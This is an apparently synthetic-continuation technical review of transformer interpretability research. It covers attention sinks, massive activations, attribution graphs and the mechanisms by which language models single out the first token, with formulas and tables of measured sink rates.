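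Attention to an uninteresting token can still have an effect that varies with the text. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" on the newline before a line of verse. Comparing prompts can reveal what these positions hold because it varies with the text, but this doesn't work for the first position when the opening token is fixed, since nothing there varies.

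### What the tools could have shown

Patching and mean ablation miss constant effects, but other methods can detect them. Researchers can plot the attention weights a model computes on every run, inspect a head's weight matrices, or set its output to zero. Circuit work left the first token aside largely because of which measurements researchers chose.

The usual score for finding induction heads is an example. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) calculates it on 1,000 common tokens repeated once, so $N = 1000$:

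$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} \alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}.$$

The induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy of a repeated sequence to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. A head with a score of 0.4 puts, on average, 60% of its attention elsewhere, and the score is the same whether that 60% is spread over hundreds of tokens or falls entirely on the first token. The score also leaves out the first copy, where no token has a match yet, so it doesn't measure what an induction head does when it has nothing to copy. The same run provides the attention weights needed to measure both.

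Some researchers excluded the first position on purpose, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* did when it left the BOS position intact. The dates of published work suggest that the field as a whole was late to study attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, dates practical uses of the sink from 2023 and research into its mechanism from 2024, three years after Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit. The pattern was already visible in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, where many heads attend mostly to special marker tokens. The review lists circuits among the main explanations of the sink, which suggests that circuit analysis could address it once researchers studied it directly.

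### Attention patterns taken as given

Attribution graphs, a more recent form of circuit analysis, leave a different gap because of how researchers build them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder, a substitute network trained to produce the same outputs from a much larger set of units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the graph shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

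To make these contributions add up exactly, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did in their thought experiment. The graph can then show what a head moved from one token to another, but not why it attended there. Their example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", the central step of the induction circuit, which researchers could already explain in 2021.

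The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of features on the option labelled B. The graph omits how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determines where heads attend. It would not explain an attention sink either. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, the graph includes 0.9 as a fixed number. It might have an edge for what the head reads from that token, but it cannot have one for why the weight is so high.

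Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even in those cases the explanations cover a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Frozen attention is one cause of these gaps, and the transcoder's imperfect reconstruction of the model is another. The graph represents the difference between the model and its reconstruction by error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When a user garbled the spelling in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

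Ablation experiments can have the same restriction. Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation, which removes everything a head contributes, from pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps the head's influence on where later heads attend. Their main results table reports only pattern-preserving ablations. A previous-token head helps induction mainly by changing where a later head attends, so a pattern-preserving ablation would leave most of its contribution in place.

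### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, the same group published a method for the missing step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two residual streams. They write each stream as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error:

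$$x_t = \sum_a f_a(t)\,d_a + b + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $f_a(t)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $t$ and $d_a$ is its direction. Multiplying out the score between positions $t$ and $j$ gives one term for every pair of features,

$$f_a(t)\,f_c(j)\;d_a^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,d_c,$$

plus terms that involve the biases and errors. With a hundred active features at each position there are 10,000 such pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

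For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms indicated that the relevant heads favoured both names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

The method also helped explain how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour is right for a banana, and others do so when it is wrong. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

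Some of the terms do not depend on the current token's features. In the multiple-choice example, the constant bias on the query side combined with "correct answer" features on the key side, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers regardless of the current token. Such a constant preference would cancel in a comparison of two prompts, but the decomposition shows it as a separate term. In principle, the decomposition could also show a constant preference for the first token.

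It still explains attention scores rather than attention weights. A token's weight depends on the scores of all its competitors, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. They note that their own analysis would miss this because it considers one pair of tokens at a time.

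Suppose an induction head gives the first token a score of 5 and 99 other tokens a score of 0. The first token receives $e^5/(e^5 + 99)$, or 60% of the attention. If one of the 99 is instead a match with a score of 9, it receives 97%, and the first token's share drops to about 2%. The first token's score is still 5, so no list of feature pairs for that score could explain the change.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable parts, and find that high attention scores arise when the features of a query and a key align within one of these parts.

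### Features spread over several heads

So far, explanations have treated each attention head separately. If a model distributes one function over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, each head may look meaningless on its own.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features spread across several attention heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could move information through any weighted combination of the layer's heads. They then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

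A further experiment suggested that features also extend across layers. A set of features trained jointly on the heads of layers 4 and 10 reached the same error as two separately trained sets, with about half as many features active.

Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The comparison favours a substitute that can combine heads, because it is more flexible than one that cannot and should compress the layer at least as well whether or not the model itself combines heads. The loss of interpretability is harder to explain by flexibility, but it rests on the researchers' own inspection. Luger and colleagues, in the same group, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of a feature spread across heads in a real large language model. They would be persuaded by one behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together.

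A head with several functions is not evidence of superposition, because a head can write in many directions. A feed-forward neuron writes in only one, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. The line-width head could therefore handle years, split words and newlines separately without help from other heads, but Luger and colleagues have not determined whether it does.

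### Heads that compensate for one another

An ablation measures a component's contribution accurately only if the rest of the model behaves as before. Later components can compensate for the ablated one, which is called self-repair or the hydra effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Sally", and a later head that had added nothing adds 1.5 when the first head is ablated. The ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.5.

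Kamath and colleagues saw what looks like self-repair in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. They suspected that when some heads stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers began to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. This result supports their explanation, but it comes from one prompt, and they left a detailed study to later work.

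Self-repair differs from the redundancy in Singh and colleagues' two-layer model because the other heads change what they do. Freezing attention patterns prevents that change, but it also hides every legitimate effect a head has on where later heads attend. A previous-token head, for example, would seem to contribute almost nothing to induction. If the patterns are not frozen, other heads may compensate for an ablated head and hide part of its contribution.

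## What are attention sinks and massive activations?

Researchers saw attention sinks in BERT several years before anyone named them. BERT's input has a classification marker at the start and a separator between segments of text. In 2019, Clark and colleagues plotted the average attention each BERT head gives to each kind of token. Their plot, which Su and colleagues reprint in their review, shows that heads in early layers favour the classification marker, those in middle layers the separator, and those in deep layers periods and commas. These tokens often take more than half of a head's attention. Heads attend to separators even more when the current token is itself a separator.

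BERT has no causal mask, so every token can attend to all positions. In decoder-only models, only the first position is available to every token, and the same concentration of attention falls mainly there. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) credits the term "attention sink" to Xiao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 while working on models that process very long streams of text. These models break down if the first tokens drop out of memory. In Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, while all heads in deeper layers concentrate on the first token. Their working definition covered the first four tokens. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the BOS token alone draws by far the most attention.

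Su and colleagues stress that a token is a sink only if it receives a large share of attention and also carries little information. A name that many heads attend to because it answers the question therefore doesn't qualify. Researchers usually measure only the share of attention and assume that the opening token is uninformative. That assumption is safe for a BOS token but less so for a text that opens with an important word.

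### The sink rate

The standard measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of $T$ tokens, they first average the attention that one head gives to position $k$, over all the tokens that can attend to it:

$$\bar\alpha_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T}\alpha_{tk}^{(l,h)}.$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The sink rate is the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

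$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big(\bar\alpha_k^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\big),$$

where the model has $L$ layers of $H$ heads, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the first position, the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1.

The table describes a toy model with two layers and two heads per layer. It gives each head's average attention to the first token in a 64-token text and in a four-token text.

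| Head | What it does | 64 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | Attends equally to all tokens so far | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | Attends to the previous token | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | Later tokens give the first token 60% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | Later tokens give the first token 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3, two of the four heads count as having a sink, so the sink rate is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the rate to 25%. With four tokens and a threshold of 0.3, the rate is 100%, because even heads with no preference for the first token have few other tokens to attend to. Gu and colleagues found that the rate also falls with length in real models, more clearly at high thresholds. They chose 0.3 because it is reasonably strict but not too sensitive to length, and they recommend fixing the length, for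 example at 64 tokens.

### How common are sinks?

At that threshold, Gu and colleagues measured the following sink rates for the first position, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

The subject of the text made almost no difference, and random tokens still produced a sink in most heads. Further training for chat left Llama 3 8B at 98.9% but lowered Mistral 7B to 88.3%. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters.

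The zeros in the last column appear because all of the tokens share the attention that the first would otherwise receive, not because these heads went back to attending by content. Llama and Mistral add no positional information to the residual stream. If every token is the same, each head averages identical value vectors, so every position ends up with the same residual stream as the first, including its massive activations.

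Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured a rate of 93.7% for Llama 3.1 8B with a BOS token, also at a threshold of 0.3. Barbero and colleagues report that about 80% of heads form strong sinks in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of the same family. Side by side, these figures suggest that the larger model has fewer sinks. But Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for this comparison, and at that threshold the order reverses:

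| Model | Heads | Sink rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The 93.7% and 46.0% figures for the 8B model come from different texts, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. It suggests that nearly half of the model's heads give the first token between 30% and 80% of their attention on average. These heads have a sink but still leave a good deal of attention for other tokens.

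Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the BOS token in the 405B model. That describes the average attention weight, whereas the table gives a share of heads. If the weight on BOS exceeds 0.8 in 78.3% of heads, the average across all heads must be above 62%, but it need not be near 80%. The section they cite for details reports only the share of heads, so the 80% figure is probably a loose statement of the same result.

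### What an average over layers hides

Removing the BOS token from the input of Llama 3.1 8B lowers the sink rate from 93.7% to 89.4%, and almost all of the drop comes from the first two layers. Peng and colleagues found that the rate in the other 30 layers was 95.39% with the BOS token and 95.35% without it. Each layer has 32 heads, so the percentages imply that about 44 of the 64 heads in the first two layers have a sink when the BOS token is present, and practically none do when it is absent.

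The same early-layer effect lowers the overall rate more in a shallower model. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, removing the BOS token lowers the rate from 90.3% to 79.5%. Outside the first two layers, the drop is again less than one point. In Mistral 7B, the rate falls from 87.5% to 1.9%, and excluding early layers from the calculation makes no difference. The same drop in the overall rate could come from a model losing its sinks in two layers or losing some in every layer.

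Averaging over texts has a similar drawback, because a head that passes the threshold on average may still attend elsewhere on particular texts. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) compared two prompts in Pythia 410M, one that produced strong sinks and one that produced weak ones. In the early layers, the heads mixed information between tokens to almost the same degree on both prompts. Attention to the BOS token differed in the middle and late layers.

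Other criteria give different results. One study in Su and colleagues' review found that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. A head can meet this criterion when the first token gets a weight of only 10%, if no other token gets more. Another criterion requires the total attention a token receives to exceed a large multiple, such as 1,000, of the average over tokens. That average is always 1, because every token distributes a total weight of 1. With a multiple of 1,000, no token can qualify in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens, while in a text of 4,096 tokens an average weight of about 24% is enough.

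### A few very large numbers

Massive activations are a property of the residual stream, and one can find them without looking at attention at all. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, recorded the stream after each layer and compared the size of every number in it with the median. (The lead author, Mingjie Sun, is not the Shangwen Sun who led *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.) They call an activation massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. These are the five largest absolute values they found in one layer's output:

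| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

Mingjie Sun and colleagues call the definition loose, and some values are borderline. In Llama 2 7B, they count only four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence. They leave out the fifth-largest value, which is well above 100 but less than 800 times the median. In Llama 2 70B, some values exceed 15,000.

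Shangwen Sun and colleagues list five regularities of massive activations that recur across models and prompts. Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, in a few channels and on a few tokens. The affected channels spike together, and the ratios between their values stay nearly fixed.

The channels with massive activations depend on the model. In Llama 2 7B, they are channels 1415 and 2533 of 4,096, and in Llama 2 13B, they are 2100 and 4743. Over 100 texts, the two largest activations in the 7B model averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, or about 5.5% of their size. In the 13B model, both were negative, with standard deviations of about 1% of their size. Ordinary activations have standard deviations larger than their average.

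The values for Llama 2 7B also show the fixed ratio. A typical text has two spike tokens in this model, each with two massive activations. If the two largest values belong to one token and the next two to the other, the ratios are 2,622/1,547 = 1.69 and 802/477 = 1.68. The averages over 100 texts give 1.70. The second token's values are less than a third the size of the first's, but they point in almost the same direction.

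Earlier work had found outlier features, which are channels with large values for many tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues treat this work as the first observation of massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue that outlier features and massive activations are different, and their check supports this for the models they examined. They used the earlier definition of an outlier feature, which requires a channel's values to exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They found 10 such channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of these contained the massive activations.

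### Rise, plateau and fall

The largest values do not build up gradually with depth. In Llama 2 7B, they are ordinary after the first layer and massive after the second. They then stay almost constant until layer 30 and fall back before the output. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found the same course in other Llama and Qwen models and traced the rise to one or two early feed-forward layers. They number attention and feed-forward layers separately. Converted to whole Transformer layers, their results are:

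| Model | Layers | Values rise in layer | Values fall in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

After massive activations appear and before they disappear, each layer typically adds values to the affected channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. The massive activations therefore persist until late layers cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign.

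Mingjie Sun and colleagues independently reported the same starting layers, 2 and 4, for the two Llama 2 models. Cancedda, who studied the size of whole vectors instead of single channels, also found that an early feed-forward layer in Llama 2 13B writes a very large vector at the BOS token. The last few layers erase this vector and then replace it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the middle phase, which starts with the massive activations, at about 20 to 85% of a model's depth. This range fits where the massive activations start in Qwen3 8B, but it doesn't fit Llama 2 7B, where the plateau begins after 6% of the layers and lasts until about 94%.

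Sinks are also scarce in the lowest layers of some models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters through training. In Pythia 1B, heads that attend mainly to the first position (sink heads) appeared after about 2% of training, in several middle and late layers at once, and the four lowest layers never developed any. In the finished models, sink heads made up 52 to 81% of all heads. Every layer with an induction head also had at least one sink head, so sinks occur in the same layers as the circuits that researchers have studied most. Some of that overlap would occur by chance because sink heads are so common.

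### Which tokens are affected?

Nearly any token can carry massive activations if it comes first. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the first position, and in every model more than 98% became spike tokens. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 out of 32,000 did. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data. The same items seldom became spike tokens at later positions.

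The tokens that have massive activations differ between models, even within one model family. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in Llama 2 13B and GPT-2. Llama 2 7B also has them on the first period or newline in the text. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, they also appear on commas and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In texts of 4,096 tokens, the affected tokens in Mixtral are mostly near the beginning.

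*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found other tokens that become sinks only in the middle layers, draw less attention than the primary sink and last for a variable number of layers. Particular feed-forward layers produce these sinks by turning a token's vector towards the direction of the primary sink. When the vector these layers write is longer, the token receives more attention and remains a sink for more layers. These sinks fall into three levels in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B.

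The primary sink weakens in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks emerge. Researchers usually calculate the sink rate for the first position alone, so it does not detect attention to secondary sinks. Barbero and colleagues found weaker BOS sinks in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models and concluded that heads there are more active, but some of those heads may instead have shifted their attention to a secondary sink.

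### How often do the two phenomena coincide?

In the middle layers of ordinary pretrained models, attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared attention in Llama 2 7B before and after the massive activations appear. From layer 3 onwards, most attention went to the two tokens with massive activations, the first token and a delimiter. Phi-2, another small language model, showed the same pattern. However, the overlap is only in which tokens are involved, and some heads in these layers still attend by content.

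The first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B are an exception. About 44 heads there have a sink on the BOS token, but most of these sinks probably do not depend on massive activations, because in the closely related Llama 3 8B the first token's residual stream becomes unusually large only from about the second layer. The opposite happens with repeated tokens, where every token has massive activations but the sink rate is zero.

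Training choices can separate attention sinks from massive activations more completely. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard version had a sink rate of 46% and a largest activation of 3,818. When they replaced its normalisation with a function that limits each number separately, the sink rate rose to 61% and the largest activation fell to 153. Another version, trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, had a sink rate of 13% and a largest activation of 38,470.

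## How does a model recognise the first token?

Before a model can write massive activations at the first position, it must compute something there that it does not compute elsewhere. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the token "the" has the same embedding at the start of a text as it does 500 tokens in, and position affects how well a query matches a key only through the distance between the two tokens.

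Even so, the vocabulary test by Shangwen Sun and colleagues leaves little doubt that the models can distinguish the first position from the others. In that position, the share of the vocabulary that became spike tokens ranged from 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. The rare characters that did not spike had embeddings close to their initial values, probably because they appeared too seldom for training to change them much.

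### The BOS token and the position code

Two cues seem obvious, the embedding of the BOS token and the rotation for position 1. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested both. They first swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in texts of 64 tokens, and measured the sink rate at the usual threshold of 0.3:

| Model | First position, normal text | First position after the swap | BOS token at position 16 |
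|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

The BOS token creates a sink even in the middle of a text. But in the two Llama models, an ordinary word at the first position attracts nearly as much attention as the BOS token did there, so these models must also recognise the position. Mistral relies mostly on the BOS token.

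For the second test, Kiya and colleagues removed the BOS token and gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. Across the five models, the largest drop in the sink rate was small, from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2 7B, and in Mistral 7B the rate rose from 3% to 15%. The models clearly don't recognise the first token by its key's rotation, but the test doesn't exclude every effect of the position code, because the queries kept their original rotations.

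That leaves the causal mask. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces absolute position in models with rotated queries and keys to two sources, both involving the mask. One is that the softmax at position $t$ adds up $t$ terms, so its denominator depends on $t$. The other is that the first token attends only to itself, so no other token affects its residual stream at any layer.

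### One value vector or an average

Since each head at the first position outputs the token's own value vector, the whole attention layer contributes

$$\Big(\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\, x_1 ,$$

where $x_1$ is the rescaled copy of the first token's stream. The matrix in brackets is the same for every text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that attention at this position is a fixed linear map, which steers almost any first token towards one particular direction. An early feed-forward layer then amplifies whatever points that way.

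At every position after the first, each head can average the value vectors of several tokens. Some heads still attend mostly to one token, but that token usually differs between heads, so the sum of their outputs is still a mixture.

Peng and colleagues estimate how much this mixing changes the output with a simple geometric model. They assume that all value vectors have length 1 and lie on a cone around a shared direction $u$:

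$$v_j = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\; s_j .$$

The number $a$ is the cosine of the angle between each value vector and the axis of the cone. Each $s_j$ is a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to $u$ and otherwise random. If a head gives token $j$ the weight $p_j$, its output is

$$c = \sum_j p_j v_j = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sum_j p_j s_j .$$

The shared part keeps its full length $a$ because the weights sum to one. The individual parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. On average, the products of different $s_j$ are zero, so the squared length of their weighted sum is just $\sum_j p_j^2$, and

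$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the length is 1 for any $a$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has $\sum_j p_j^2 = 1/n$. With $a = 0.5$ and 64 tokens, the length falls to $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75/64}$, or about 0.51.

Peng and colleagues also measured the length of the first layer's attention output in Llama 3.1 8B, on texts without a BOS token. The table compares their figures with the model's prediction for even attention.

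| Tokens before the current one | Cone model, $a = 0.5$ | Llama 3.1 8B, measured | Measured, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Both series fall quickly and then flatten, but the measured one falls more slowly and less far. Raising $a$ to 0.67 would match the final measured value of 0.68, but would still predict 0.85 for the second token, compared with the measured 0.94. Uneven attention probably accounts for much of the difference, since a head's output loses almost no length when the head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The decline is even smaller in Llama 3.2 1B, from 1.04 to 0.87.

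### Making a later token look like the first

If the first token stands out because it attends only to itself, the same restriction should turn any other token into a sink. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the mask in Llama 2 7B so that the token ten places after the first could attend only to itself. Later tokens could still attend to everything before them. The isolated token became a new sink, and the same thing happened in Llama 3 8B.

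Kiya and colleagues did a similar experiment in five models. They fixed the attention weights at position 16 so that the token there gave itself a weight of 1, and they also tried this in only some of the layers. These are the sink rates for position 16, on texts without a BOS token:

| Model | No change | All layers | First three layers | First layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 77.2% | 2.4% |
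| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 47.4% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 13.9% |

The token at position 16 also developed massive activations, though these were weaker in Mistral. Isolating it in three middle or three late layers had almost no effect, so the model must determine early which token counts as first.

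The first token remains a sink alongside the new one. In Llama 2 7B, the sink rate at the first position stayed at 91.6%. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, however, it dropped from 88.2% to 53.6%, and the rate at position 16 was only 1%. The isolated token receives some of the attention that the first token used to receive alone, but rarely more than half of a head's total.

These results are the strongest evidence for the causal-mask explanation, because changing one thing produces the whole phenomenon at an arbitrary position. They show that isolating a token is sufficient to produce it in most of the models tested. It is harder to say what the later layers respond to in an isolated token.

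### Length or direction?

Peng and colleagues propose that the feed-forward layers detect the extra length of the first token's attention output. Length is a weak cue, since the first token's output is only 6% longer than the second's in their measurements.

An experiment by Li and colleagues also counts against length alone. They took the attention output $o$ of a token in the middle of a text and moved it away from the average value vector $\mu$ by a factor $\lambda$:

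$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu).$$

Increasing $\lambda$ turned the token into a sink. Multiplying the whole vector by $\lambda$ instead also lengthened the vector, but did not turn the token into a sink.

The cone model helps explain why the two operations differ. With $a = 0.5$, a value vector has a shared part of length 0.5 and an individual part of length 0.87. Averaging over 64 tokens preserves the shared part but shrinks the individual part to 0.11, so the averaged output lies only about 12 degrees from the shared direction, compared with 60 degrees for the first token's unaveraged output. Multiplying the averaged output's deviation from the mean by 8 restores the individual part and the 60-degree angle, while multiplying the whole vector by 8 leaves the angle at 12 degrees. On this reading, the larger share of the token's own content matters, and the extra length is mostly a by-product.

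Li and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of variance. They fed Llama 2 7B texts of random tokens and recorded how much each channel of the first layer's averaged values varied from text to text. The variance was by far the highest at the first position and dropped steeply after that. (With a fixed BOS token, it would be zero at the first position.) In the cone model, this variance is the second term, $(1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2$, so the two groups measured closely related quantities.

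The two papers disagree about how much the first token's output varies across texts. Peng and colleagues write that it keeps a more stable direction because nothing dilutes it, while Li and colleagues find that it varies more than any other token's output. The cone model supports Li and colleagues, because the averaging that later tokens undergo removes the parts in which texts differ. But the cone model cannot be the full explanation. A feed-forward layer that reacts to almost every possible first token needs some component that these tokens share and later tokens lack. The cone model has no such component, so training has to supply it.

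### How Llama 2 marks the first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues looked for this component in Llama 2 7B in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). After the first attention layer, a flat boundary can separate the vectors of first tokens from those of later tokens. A single neuron in the first feed-forward layer separates them perfectly.

The attention heads of the first layer recognise the first token indirectly, by detecting that it has no other tokens to attend to, which in ordinary text is true only at the start. In these heads, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the token's score with itself is low and it attends to other tokens when there are any. The first token can attend only to itself, so it is the only one for which these heads return the token's own value vector, and that vector marks it as first. For many tokens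 the output of one head is enough, and different heads mark different groups of tokens.

This account broadly fits the isolation experiments, but not in every detail. If the first layer alone marks the token, then forcing a token to attend to itself in that layer should be enough to make it a sink, but in Llama 2 7B doing so raised the sink rate only to 2.4%. The second attention layer, which also comes before the feed-forward layer that writes the massive activations, may mix in enough information from other tokens to blur the mark, though nobody seems to have tested this.

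Yona and colleagues found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2, although Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral share the later amplification. For Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues report that the model has identified the first position before the feed-forward layer of its second Transformer layer. When they projected the activations onto two dimensions, the first tokens formed a separate cluster. The cluster appears even earlier, inside the first feed-forward layer, if they subtract the output of a particular attention head. The subtraction is legitimate because head outputs add up in the residual stream, but the researchers picked the head that made the cluster visible, and a plot of clusters doesn't show that the model uses them. Peng and colleagues call the two Transformer layers together the P0-Sink Circuit, which consists of identification by attention followed by amplification.

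### Why periods and newlines can pass for the first token

Sinks also occur on delimiters in the middle of a text, where the mask lets tokens attend to earlier ones. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in the early attention layers, many heads at a period or newline put most of their attention weight on that same token, whatever precedes it. Their output is then close to the token's own value vector, and the fixed linear map applies to the token almost as it does at the first position.

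This happens because RMSNorm, after rescaling a vector, multiplies each channel by a learned scale, and the embeddings of delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the vector of these scales. Suppose two channels have scales of 2 and 0.5. RMSNorm gives a vector that lies wholly in the first channel a length of 2.83, and one that lies wholly in the second a length of 0.71. The first is four times as long, and so are its query and key. Its score with itself therefore grows by a factor of 16, while its scores with other tokens grow by a factor of only 4. If its score with itself is positive, the token will attend mostly to itself.

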